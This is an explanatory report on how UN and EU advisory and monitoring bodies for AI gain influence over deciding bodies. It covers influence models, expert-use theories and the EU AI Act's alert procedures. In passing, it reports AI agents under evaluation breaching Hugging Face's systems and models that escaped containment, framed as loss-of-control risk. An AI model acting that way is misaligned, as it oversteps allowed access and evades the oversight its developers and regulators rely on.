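# How International AI Advisory and Monitoring Bodies Gain Influence over the Bodies That Decide

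## The new AI bodies and the institutions they advise

International advisory and monitoring bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) are groups of experts, sometimes joined by interested organisations, that study the technology, warn about its risks and recommend action. They cannot bind governments or companies. The most prominent are new. The United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the European Union appointed a Scientific Panel in June 2026 under its 2024 AI Act.

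An advisory body may assess, monitor, warn or recommend, but it cannot bind anyone. Its deciding body is the larger institution that receives the advice and makes the decision. An advisory body's mandate is the legal text that sets its tasks, rights and limits. An advisory body matters to the extent that its work changes what people in the deciding body do. The AI bodies have had only months to have such an effect, so most of the evidence on how this happens comes from older bodies in climate science, data protection, finance and EU lawmaking.

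### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly, where each of the 193 UN member states has a vote, created the UN panel on 26 August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and deal only with non-military AI. They must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, meaning that they may set out the evidence on a policy question but may not tell governments which policy to choose. They can also publish thematic briefs (shorter papers on single issues), and their co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

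The panel's predecessor was the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. Its final report, in 2024, proposed both a scientific panel and a global dialogue among governments. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the new panel, the earlier body gave the Secretary-General policy advice for a limited time, while the panel is a permanent body for scientific assessment. The UN justifies the panel largely on the grounds that every member state receives the same assessment at the same time, whatever its technical capacity.

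The Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. They met for the first time on 3 March and elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. On 1 July they released the panel's *Preliminary Report*, which covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety. The report came out in time for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the panel's main official audience.

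The Assembly set up the Dialogue in the same resolution as the panel. It is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. It lasts two days at most and takes place alongside an existing UN conference, in Geneva one year and New York the next. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

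The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reports that 163 countries sent delegations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, from the think tank Brookings, describes the session as the first international AI forum with all 193 member states at one table, but that is true only of the invitation.

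The panel's slot was short. In the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, the organisers gave it one hour on the first morning, from 11:30 to 12:30, for the co-chairs' presentation and brief reactions from the floor. An hour of government statements and an hour of discussion with industry and civil society came before it. On that timetable the first ministers would have spoken before the panel did, although its report had been public for five days. The rest of the programme included four thematic discussions:

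- the opportunities and implications of AI for society, culture and the economy
- the gaps between countries in access and capacity
- safe and trustworthy AI
- human rights

The organisers suggested that panel members open these discussions with short remarks. They also expected the discussions to produce possible priority actions for the co-chairs to consider in their summary.

That summary is the Dialogue's only formal product, and it commits no government to anything. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs observed, none of which contains a rule or deadline. They are that AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks; that divides in infrastructure, computing power and skills persist; that human rights, especially the protection of children,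 need attention throughout an AI system's life; and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The UN panel reports each year to the Dialogue, a forum that takes no decisions. The closest the process comes to a decision is a set of "common understandings" on priority areas for AI governance. The Assembly has told the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea, to hold consultations among governments with the aim of agreeing these. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The common understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation in which member states first committed to creating the panel and the Dialogue. During that review the Assembly may also decide whether the panel's mandate continues. But the Assembly's resolutions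 are mostly recommendations. Binding rules on AI come from national parliaments, the EU and treaties, so a panel that addressed only the Dialogue would miss nearly everyone who can write such rules.

The panel can also reach governments through the General Assembly, which held its first briefing with the co-chairs on 19 June 2026, before the panel's report came out. Ressa told delegates that the member states and the Dialogue "are our primary audience", followed closely by the public, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The Assembly has also encouraged UN agencies to draw on the panel's work when they help countries build AI capacity.

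Thematic briefs give the panel some control over timing. The first brief covered an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) being evaluated at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel released the brief on 21 September, as world leaders arrived in New York for the Assembly's High-Level Week. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), explicitly links the brief to that week. The next Dialogue was more than seven months away, and an annual report would have reached governments long after the incident had left the news.

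Other meetings compete for the same ministers' time, and some may matter more. On 23 November 2026 Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called there for an international framework backed by independent oversight, as the Emirati news agency WAM reported in *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). If governments ever negotiate such a framework, they may well do so outside the Dialogue.

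### The EU's two advisory bodies and the AI Board

In the EU, advisers are much closer to the bodies that decide. The AI Act is binding law, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. These models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many kinds of task, and companies can build them into many products. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in each country, enforce much of the rest.

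The Scientific Panel advises both. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps it at 60 experts with renewable two-year terms. The Commission filled all 60 places and announced the appointments in June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of the experts work in universities. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The Commission describes the panel's core work as alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, advising on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models, and supporting national authorities. A formal warning, called a qualified alert, must be approved by a majority of the panel's members, and the AI Office must then evaluate it.

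The panel can act on request or issue advice on its own initiative. For each task, the Commission may appoint a panel member as rapporteur, responsible for drafting the advice. The AI Office and the Commission's research service provide the panel's secretariat, the permanent staff who organise its work, so the Commission's own staff help produce the advice it receives.

The Advisory Forum is larger and represents interests as well as expertise. Its members come from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, and they advise on the AI Act in general, including technical standards. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA (2026), counts 174 selected members and five permanent ones: FRA itself, the EU's cybersecurity agency and three European standards organisations. Some other counts leave out the permanent members. The Forum first met on 19 June 2026. At its second meeting, on 16 November,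 it elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

The Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the 27 member states, one of whom chairs it. The Board had met ten times by 18 November 2026, and the Commission calls it a "key advisory body". It discusses guidelines and draft implementing rules, advises the Commission and the member states, and relies on the AI Office as its secretariat. An opinion from the Forum to the Board therefore goes to another advisory body, and has to get through the Board's own discussion before the Commission or a national authority can act on it. Advising the Board may still be worthwhile, because its members represent governments that enforce part of the Act.

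| Body | Founding text | Members | Term | Audience | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 | 40 | Three years | Global Dialogue on AI Governance; General Assembly | Publish one non-prescriptive report a year, plus thematic briefs; brief the Assembly up to twice a year |
| EU Scientific Panel | AI Act, Article 68 (2024); Implementing Regulation 2025/454, March 2025 | 60 | Two years, renewable | AI Office; national market surveillance authorities | Advise on request or on its own initiative; send qualified alerts |
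| EU Advisory Forum | AI Act, Article 67 (2024) | 174, plus 5 permanent | Two years, renewable once | Commission; AI Board | Prepare opinions and recommendations on request; publish an annual activity report |

The memberships overlap a little. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, is also one of the 60 experts on the EU's.

### Formal and substantive influence

Formal influence exists when the deciding body requests, receives or mentions advice as the rules require, whether or not the advice changes anything. The UN panel had formal influence as soon as it presented its report in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Substantive influence exists when the advice changes the decision. It is much harder to show, because it requires a comparison with the decision that would have been made without the advice.

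Between a report on a desk and a changed decision there are several stages, and a five-step scale helps to keep them apart:

1. Delivered: the deciding body has the advice. A date on a letter or a slot on an agenda is proof enough.
2. Read: somebody who works on the decision has studied the advice. Questions to the advisory body are good evidence, and attendance at a presentation is weak evidence.
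3. Answered: the deciding body responds to the content, by accepting it or by giving reasons for refusing. Some mandates include a duty to reply, an obligation to act on advice or explain why not.
4. Reflected in a text: a recommendation turns up in a later law, guideline, speech or summary. The name for this is uptake, and it covers any such appearance, whatever caused it.
5. Changes the outcome: the decision is different because of the advice. Proof usually takes earlier drafts, interviews with the officials involved, or both.

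An invented case shows how the steps differ. In April the EU Scientific Panel recommends to the AI Office that companies keep the activity logs of AI agents under test for two years. The AI Office is drafting guidelines for those companies, and its draft asks for six months. The recommendation is delivered when it reaches the office. It is read when the official in charge of the draft goes through it and calls the panel's rapporteur to ask why two years and not one. It is answered in May, when the AI Office writes back that it accepts two years for agents with internet access but not for others, because small companies could not afford the storage. A reasoned rejection of the whole recommendation would also have been an answer. In July the AI Office publishes the guidelines with the two-year rule for agents with internet access, so a text now reflects the advice. If the AI Office would otherwise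 have kept the six-month period, the panel has changed the outcome.

But suppose that three national authorities had already asked in March for two years, and the AI Office had agreed with them before the panel wrote. The letter, the phone call, the reply and the guidelines could all look the same. The panel would have uptake and a courteous correspondence but no substantive influence. Anyone judging by the published documents would credit it with a rule that was coming anyway.

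Bad timing can stop the recommendation much earlier. If it had arrived in August, it would have missed the decision window, the period when advice can still change a text before officials and governments settle their positions. The AI Office might have read it with interest and replied at length, but the guidelines would have stayed the same until the next revision.

Advice also does not always go through the steps in order. The AI Office could reject the recommendation, but an inspector in one member state who had read it could start asking companies for two years of logs. The outcome would then change in a place the panel had not addressed, even though the guidelines did not mention it.

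The UN panel could not send the same recommendation, because its reports may not prescribe action. It could report that investigators of past incidents had lacked the logs they needed. The Dialogue's co-chairs might then note a concern about record-keeping in their summary, which is not binding. The outcome would change only if a government, the EU or a standards organisation used the finding to make a rule on how many months logs must be kept.

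The EU panel already has one case to place on the scale. In November 2026 the European Commission reported, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, that the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which their models escaped containment. On the Commission's account, the panel's advice reached a text that the companies had to deal with. Only the AI Office's earlier drafts could show whether it would have asked the same questions without the panel.

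## Why a deciding body listens to advice it can ignore

Officials who can ignore advice still have a reason to use it, because the adviser may know something they need and cannot easily find out themselves. Political scientists have tested this idea on two committees that comment on EU draft laws. Economists have modelled it mathematically for any organisation in which one person investigates and another decides.

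### Information in exchange for influence

The European Economic and Social Committee represents employers, workers and civil society groups, and the European Committee of the Regions consists of elected local and regional politicians. The EU treaties require the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers meet, to consult both committees on draft laws in certain fields, but neither institution has to follow their opinions. *The EU’s advisory bodies* (2026), by the European Court of Auditors, notes that lobbyists and campaign groups also compete for legislators' attention. The two committees produced 1,372 opinions between 2019 and 2024, which is a lot for legislators to read.

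*Consultative Committees in the European Union* (Panke, Hönnige and Gollub 2015) uses a sender-receiver model to explain how a committee without a vote can influence legislation. The committee (the sender) offers information to legislators (the receivers), and legislators who need the information let the committee influence the text in return. This exchange takes place only when the committee supplies what legislators demand, so the hypotheses cover both supply and demand.

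An advisory committee has more influence when it is fast and expert. Speed matters because a legislator who has already promised a vote has little use for more information. Expertise matters because knowledge of how a rule would work in practice is scarcer than general opinions about what is desirable. The committee's influence also depends on how firm the legislators' preferences are and how many specialists they employ. Evidence about a rule's effects can move a government that cares mainly about those effects, but will hardly move one that has promised its voters the rule regardless. A ministry with its own specialists has less reason to look outside for knowledge.

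The researchers tested the hypotheses with a quantitative analysis, surveys, interviews and case studies of three EU laws, which covered the European citizens' initiative, cross-border cooperation between regions and towns, and competition in postal services. According to *Voice Without Vote*, Freie Universität Berlin's summary of the underlying project, influence is most likely when the committee delivers expert recommendations quickly to legislators who have flexible preferences and lack the staff to gather the expertise themselves.

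The supply of advice is less dependable than one might expect from the model. Hönnige, Alexandrova and Panke report in *The Logic behind Institutionalised Expertise Provision in the EU* that the committees do not always respond when the institutions ask for an opinion, and that their responses range from complete endorsement to detailed recommendations. A complete endorsement may be politically welcome, but legislators learn little from it. Other opinions fail because they arrive too late or because, as Hönnige and Panke (2016) found, legislators never read them.

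This project is the closest thing to a direct test of why legislators use non-binding advice, but it ran from 2010 to 2012 and covered committees that represent interests as well as offering expertise. Its surveys and interviews record what people believe about influence, and those beliefs can be wrong. The four conditions should still apply to a panel of AI scientists, because they concern what the receiver needs and when, though the size of the effect may well differ.

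### Who decides when the superior knows less

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Its main examples come from companies, where directors often approve what managers propose, but it also mentions a supranational authority and a country. In its model, a superior holds the right to decide, and an adviser investigates and recommends.

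The model starts with several projects that look identical to a superior and her adviser. At least one is bad enough that neither would want to choose blindly. The superior puts some effort into investigating, and with probability E she learns what every project is worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. The adviser also investigates, with probability e of success, and if he succeeds he recommends the project he likes best.

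An informed superior picks the option she prefers, whatever the adviser recommends. An uninformed superior accepts his recommendation, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing, and guessing would risk a worse result. So the adviser in effect decides when he is informed and she is not. If she becomes informed with probability E and he does with probability e, this happens with probability (1 − E)e.

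Suppose E is 0.3 and e is 0.8. The adviser's probability is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the superior hires specialists and E rises to 0.7, the adviser's probability falls to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, although the adviser is as good at the job as before. Even a perfect adviser, with e at 1.0, would then reach only 0.30.

| E (superior) | e (adviser) | Superior makes her own choice | Adviser in effect decides | Neither knows enough, so nothing happens |
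|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

However much an adviser knows, his probability cannot exceed 1 − E. An advisory body may therefore gain more influence by moving to a question its deciding body has not studied than by improving its work on a familiar one. Within the model, the formula also gives the probability of substantive influence, because an uninformed superior without an adviser would do nothing. Real officials have other advisers and sources, so the figure is better read as an upper limit.

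The worked numbers hold e fixed at 0.8 when E rises, but in the model the adviser's effort falls. He works until the benefit of a little more effort equals its cost. Aghion and Tirole write this as (1 − E)b = g′(e), where b is the adviser's benefit from getting his favourite project and g′(e) is the cost of the last bit of effort. He gains less from investigating if the superior is likely to overrule him. If his effort varies in proportion to 1 − E, an adviser who reached 0.8 when E was 0.3 will reach only about 0.34 when E is 0.7, and his probability of deciding drops to about 0.10 instead of the 0.24 that fixed effort would give. Experts who give their time to a panel for little or no money may well react the same way if officials seldom need them.

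#### What the two sides must have in common

Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that the interests of superior and adviser partly agree. The degree of agreement is a number α, greater than 0 and at most 1. If the superior's favourite project would bring her a benefit B, the adviser's favourite brings her αB on average. At α = 0.5, his recommendation is worth half as much to her as her own favourite, which is still better than nothing, so she accepts it.

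If the decider expected the adviser's recommendation to harm her, she would reject it whenever she could not check it, and the adviser would have no chance of determining the decision even if he knew everything. She may also reject an unchecked recommendation when doing nothing is attractive. The model sets the value of doing nothing at zero, but a government may already have a rule that works tolerably. If that rule is worth 50 to the government and an unchecked recommendation is worth 40 on average, the government will keep the rule.

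Agreement also makes the superior less inclined to investigate. She gains (1 − αe)B from being informed, which is the value of her best project minus what she can expect from relying on the adviser. With e at 0.8, the gain is 0.6B when α is 0.5 and 0.28B when α is 0.9. As the gain shrinks, she does less research of her own, so E falls and the adviser decides more often. In this model, trust raises influence even if the adviser learns nothing new.

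Evidence that the superior can check partly substitutes for trust. Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of the serious projects would cause her a loss. She can refuse to approve anything until the adviser shows her evidence that rules this project out. This works only if the information is "hard", meaning that she can verify it once he hands it over.

Advisers sometimes do better by withholding what they know. Suppose an adviser has background knowledge that would make it easier for his superior to investigate for herself. If she becomes informed, she chooses her favourite project, which gives him a fraction β of the benefit he would get from his own. If she stays uninformed, he gets the full benefit with probability e. So he is better off sharing only if β is greater than e. When e is 0.8, for example, he shares at β = 0.9 but not at β = 0.5. A deciding body that suspects that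 its advisers have different aims therefore has reason to ask for their data and methods as well as their conclusions.

Several circumstances lower E without anybody choosing to lower it:

- Overload: a superior in charge of many subjects has less time to study each of them.
- Urgency: a superior who has to decide soon checks a proposal only briefly. If she trusts the adviser enough, she does not check it at all.
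- Shared responsibility: when several superiors have the same aims, each may leave the checking to the others.

Superiors whose aims conflict can weaken an adviser's influence, because each has a reason to investigate the adviser's proposal and may veto it. Aghion and Tirole add that an adviser can sometimes play them off against one another, so the result depends on the rules by which they decide.

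The model implies that the UN panel will have the most influence with governments that have no technical agencies of their own. But the governments with the most power over AI developers, such as those of the United States and China, have more expertise at home and so a higher E. In the EU, the more evaluators the AI Office hires, the more the Scientific Panel's influence will depend on questions those evaluators have not examined.

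Panke and colleagues found in EU practice roughly what Aghion and Tirole derived in theory. Legislators without specialist staff correspond to a low E and an expert committee to a high e, and legislators with flexible preferences are more likely to find a recommendation acceptable. However, the model treats knowledge as all or nothing and includes only one adviser, while real legislators have dozens.

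### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

In the model, the superior knows how good her adviser is and how far their interests agree. Officials who receive a report have to judge both for themselves. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) studied efforts to apply science to environmental and development problems, and concluded that these efforts are more likely to succeed when they make information more credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. Information is credible when its users regard the evidence and reasoning as sound, relevant (the paper's word is "salient") when it bears on something they have to decide, and legitimate when they believe its producers treated different interests and values fairly.

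Credibility corresponds to the superior's belief that e is high, and legitimacy to her belief that the adviser's interests are close enough to her own. Relevance has no counterpart in the formula because, in the model, the adviser and superior always consider the same decision. In practice, advice often fails because they are considering different ones.

The previous section's invented finding was that investigators of AI incidents lacked the activity logs they needed. A ministry drafting rules on record-keeping would consider this finding credible if other specialists could check the incidents described. It would consider it relevant if the report included how far back the investigators had needed to look, because the ministry has to decide how many months of logs must be kept. It might still set aside a credible, relevant finding if it believed the report was written to benefit large companies,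 which can afford the storage.

Raising all of them together matters because the obvious ways to raise one can lower another. Officials who help frame a panel's questions make the answers more relevant, but outsiders may then doubt that the panel is independent. Adding members from more countries and sectors may make the process fairer but the report slower and vaguer. Cash and colleagues recommend deliberately managing the boundary between researchers and decision-makers, so that each side keeps the other's needs in mind. Their conclusion comes from environmental and development work, where governments and scientists have often cooperated for years. New AI panels have had no time to build such relationships.

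### Experts as cover for decisions already made

All these accounts assume that officials want information in order to decide better. Boswell (2008) makes the main objection in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, where she argues that organisations are just as likely to value expertise for what it signals. She distinguishes three uses. In instrumental use, officials draw on knowledge to improve what their organisation does. In legitimising use, they want the organisation to look competent, so that others accept its claim to money or powers. In substantiating use, they want support for a position they already hold.

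How an organisation mainly uses research depends partly on how it is judged. Boswell borrows a distinction between action organisations, judged by the results of their work, and political organisations, judged by what they declare and decide. An action organisation that sees gaps in its knowledge tends to use research instrumentally, while a political organisation tends to use it to show that it is serious. Both can also use research to substantiate a policy, which is likely when the policy is contested and the opponents accept evidence as a way of settling the dispute. If they see the question as one of values or interests, to be settled by popular support, experts are less useful as allies.

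Boswell studied the European Migration Network, which the Commission's department for justice and home affairs set up in 2002. Its official purpose was instrumental, to provide better data for better policy. Boswell interviewed nine Commission and national officials, surveyed ten of the department's officials, observed three meetings and read the documents. She found that the Commission had begun with no clear idea of what the network should study, but wanted well-reputed independent researchers to run it. The first big study was so broad and its summary so controversial that the Commission cancelled the planned launch in 2005 and published an edited version the next year. A study of reception systems for asylum seekers came out after the relevant law was in force.

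Few of the department's policy staff knew of the network's studies, and they took their information from research institutes and conferences instead. The Commission sent glossy brochures to members of the European Parliament and others, with letters from the department's director-general. Later studies were better timed. The Commission chose some of them, such as one on migrant health workers, because they might prepare governments for subjects that the Council found too sensitive. By then government officials had largely replaced the independent researchers, because interior ministries wanted control over information on migration.

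Boswell chose a department with a weak mandate and a highly contested subject, where symbolic use was especially likely, and calls the study a first probe of the theory's plausibility. It shows that a network can look well connected to policy while contributing little to it, but it cannot show how common this is.

For *How does the European Commission use scientific expertise?* (2015), Rimkutė and Haverland sent a questionnaire in 2011 to 423 academics who had sat on the Commission's expert groups, and 120 replied. Each respondent judged twelve statements, four for each of Boswell's uses. Of the respondents, 97 per cent agreed that the Commission had used scientific knowledge to understand existing issues better, and 82 per cent that the knowledge had gone into the legislative proposal. But 70 per cent agreed that the department in charge had used it to justify choices already made.

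The more pointed statements found less support. Thirty-five per cent agreed that the Commission had a clear vision that the scientists' presence did not change, while 54 per cent disagreed. Only 18 per cent thought that the department had used their knowledge for prestige rather than for the proposal. Rimkutė and Haverland conclude that instrumental use predominates. They discount the 70 per cent because the answers to that statement went together with the answers about instrumental use in the statistical analysis, and because they think its wording was too general. But officials may have both learned from the scientists and used them as support in the same case. The answers come from the scientists themselves, who had some reason to believe that their work mattered, and concern only the drafting stage.

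*The European Commission, Expert Groups, and the Policy Process* (Metz, 2015) offers evidence for the mixed reading. It compares how Commission departments drafted 48 proposals between 1999 and 2009. The departments consulted expert groups on almost three-quarters of the proposals. They used the groups politically, to support a position or broker a compromise, as often as they used them to solve technical problems. Most departments used the same group in more than one way on the same proposal. They often needed technical knowledge at the start and, towards the end, arguments against opponents in the Council and the Parliament.

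The order of events therefore helps to separate real use from cover. If officials ask an open question before they have a draft, and the draft then follows an answer they did not expect, they have probably used the advice to decide. If they settle on a rule, meet opposition and only then ask for an expert opinion, they are probably looking for support. Boswell's indicators add other things to look for:

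| What to look at | Instrumental use | Legitimising use | Substantiating use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of topics | Follows what the organisation needs for its work | Has only a loose connection with its policy goals | Follows the points in dispute |
| Contact with decision-makers | Close, with strong interest in the findings | Loose | Some, mostly about which findings help |
| Publicity | Of no great interest to officials | Wide | Selective, aimed at the people officials need to persuade |

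How an office handles unwelcome advice is the best indication of why it asked for advice. An office that publishes only a panel's favourable opinions probably wanted just cover for its decisions, while one that changes its draft after the panel contradicts it is very unlikely to have wanted only that. Either pattern takes several pieces of advice to see, and outsiders can see it only if somebody records the unfavourable ones.

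Advice that gives one institution political cover may also influence another. Suppose the AI Office has already decided that it wants records kept for longer and quotes the EU panel in support. The panel has not changed the Office's mind. But if the quotation persuades national governments that had opposed the rule, the panel has changed the outcome at the next stage, provided its judgement was honest and independent of what the Office wanted to hear.

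By Boswell's criteria, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance resembles a political organisation because it produces discussions and a summary. The likelier danger there is that the UN panel's reports will be used symbolically. The AI Office enforces law against companies that can challenge its decisions, so it has strong reasons to want correct advice. It also has reasons to want well-known experts on its side. The EU panel's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic suggest instrumental use, but the Commission's public announcement of them also served to show that the office had scientists behind it.

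## Writing a mandate that obliges others to respond

Officials who want experts mainly as cover can ignore an opinion that contradicts them. No mandate can make them agree with it, but the founding text of an advisory body can make it harder for them to ignore it quietly. Five kinds of provision matter most:

- An own-initiative right lets the body issue advice that nobody has requested. Without it, officials can avoid an awkward answer by never asking the question.
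- Access to information lets it see what companies or governments hold. Without access it knows only what is public, and the deciding body can read that for itself.
- A duty to reply keeps officials from passing over the advice in silence.
- A deadline makes the reply arrive while it can still lead to something.
- Publication lets outsiders see the advice and, ideally, the reply.

The provisions depend on one another. Officials with a duty to reply but no deadline can answer after they have settled the text. If both the advice and the reply stay secret, only the officials know whether they followed the rule. The EU's Scientific Panel has a version of all five provisions, with gaps. The UN panel has little beyond an own-initiative right and a public platform.

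### How an alert moves through the AI Office

Article 68 of the AI Act lists the EU panel's tasks but leaves the procedures to the Commission, which also receives the panel's warnings. The Commission set the procedures, including the rules for handling those warnings, in Implementing Regulation 2025/454, after a committee of member states had given its opinion.

Under the European Commission's regulation, panel members may decide at any time to prepare a qualified alert, the panel's formal warning about a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office therefore cannot keep a model off the agenda by not asking about it, though it pays members only for work it has requested. If three members want to hear evidence from companies or other interested parties, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise a hearing, and the Commission must publish its conclusions.

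Under Article 90 of the Act (European Commission online edition), the panel can issue an alert only if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, and the Commission can also decide that a smaller model is equivalent. An alert that a model meets the conditions can lead the Commission to designate it as having systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

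The alert has to give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact point at the company. The panel can add whatever else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself.

At least a simple majority of the panel's members must then approve the alert, which means 31 of 60 even if some do not vote. If only 40 vote, more than three-quarters of them must approve. The panel's rules of procedure could make approval easier, because the regulation requires them to cover voting by silence, in which members who do not object count as agreeing. But the panel can adopt those rules only if its secretariat, which the Commission provides, agrees.

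The panel then sends the alert through a secure interface that the AI Office has to supply, and can later correct, change or withdraw it through the same interface. Security matters because a warning about a dangerous capability may contain details that would help an attacker, and because companies will want their trade secrets protected.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to launch any measures. Before it decides, it may ask for more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the information arrives. Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March, so the deadline is 15 March. On 12 March the AI Office asks for technical details, and the panel supplies them on 26 March. On a literal reading of the regulation, the two weeks start again and the AI Office has until 9 April, nearly six weeks after the panel first sent the alert. The regulation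 doesn't limit the number of such requests, so a panel that wants a quick decision should include in its first alert everything the AI Office could reasonably ask for.

If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, the body of member-state representatives. The secretariat, after consulting the panel's chair, then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures. This gives the panel a second chance to affect the outcome, at the stage when officials choose between a mild measure and a severe one. The Act offers three main kinds:

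- Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information from the company, which must supply them and risks a fine if they are incorrect, incomplete or misleading.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the Board. The Commission can demand access, including to source code, and can appoint experts from the panel to do the work.
- Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the company reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the company offers commitments of its own during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding.

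The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act often build on each other. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request steps against that risk. A single alert could therefore lead first to a letter and, over some months, to a recall.

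The Commission can do all of this without an alert, though, so the alert's main legal effect is to force a decision by a set date. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One set covered safety and security, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

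An alert also cannot extend the Act to conduct it does not cover. Citing reporting in the *New York Times*, Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Even if a panel wrote an excellent alert about such an incident, the Commission might lack the power to act on it.

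### Closing an alert without giving reasons

If the AI Office decides against any measure, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to explain why. The legislators seem to have expected more, since Recital 163 in the Act's preamble states that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But recitals explain a law's purpose without creating obligations, and Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert.

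The AI Office can close an alert without many outsiders learning of it. It has to tell the Board about the measures it takes, but no provision requires it to report the alerts it closes. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the "strategic interests of the Union". That last exception is broad. It is unclear whether an alert counts as an opinion or recommendation, and the list of documents for publication does not include the AI Office's replies.

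One argument for the gap is that a published explanation could warn a company of a coming investigation or reveal a weakness it has not yet repaired. That is a good reason to keep the explanation from the public, but not from the panel, whose members have all signed declarations of confidentiality. The AI Office can still choose to explain its decisions, and if it does so for the panel's first few alerts, the panel will find it easier to expect explanations later.

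Elsewhere, the same regulation does require the AI Office to give reasons if it refuses a panel's request for the Commission to seek a company's documents. The rapporteur for one of the panel's tasks must make the request, and at least a third of the members, 20 of 60, must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers only what the task needs.

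The AI Office then has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it can likewise ask for more details. If it agrees, it may prepare a request for the Commission to issue to the company. It also reports regularly to the Board on the requests it has received and its decisions. National market surveillance authorities that ask for the panel's help and do not get it are also entitled to reasons.

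| Procedure | Support needed | Time limit for the AI Office | Must it explain a refusal? | What the AI Board hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | 31 of 60 members | Two weeks from a complete alert | No | Measures, but not necessarily closed alerts |
| Request for a company's information | Rapporteur and 20 of 60 members | Two weeks from a complete request | Yes | All requests and decisions, in regular reports |
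| National authority's request for the panel's help | The authority alone | Two weeks from a complete request | Yes | No reporting rule |

The panel needs fewer votes to get a reasoned answer than to issue its strongest warning. Members who suspect a problem but doubt that the AI Office will act could start with an information request. They either receive the documents or learn in writing why the AI Office thinks the documents are unnecessary, and the Board hears about it too.

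Even when the AI Office agrees to share the documents, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see them, for a limited time and by secure means. The rapporteur must first declare that the information will serve only the stated purpose, and the AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality. If the three members concluded that the model was dangerous, they would need votes for an alert from 28 colleagues who had not seen the documents.

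The rules on requesting information also weaken the members' right to act on their own initiative. Members may begin an alert themselves, but only a rapporteur can request a company's information, and the members do not appoint the rapporteur. One article of the regulation gives that choice to the Commission, and another gives it to the secretariat. A group working on its own initiative may therefore have to rely on public evidence, although Recital 163 presents information requests as the way to equip the panel for this work. A better drafted mandate would let any group of members with enough support name its own rapporteur.

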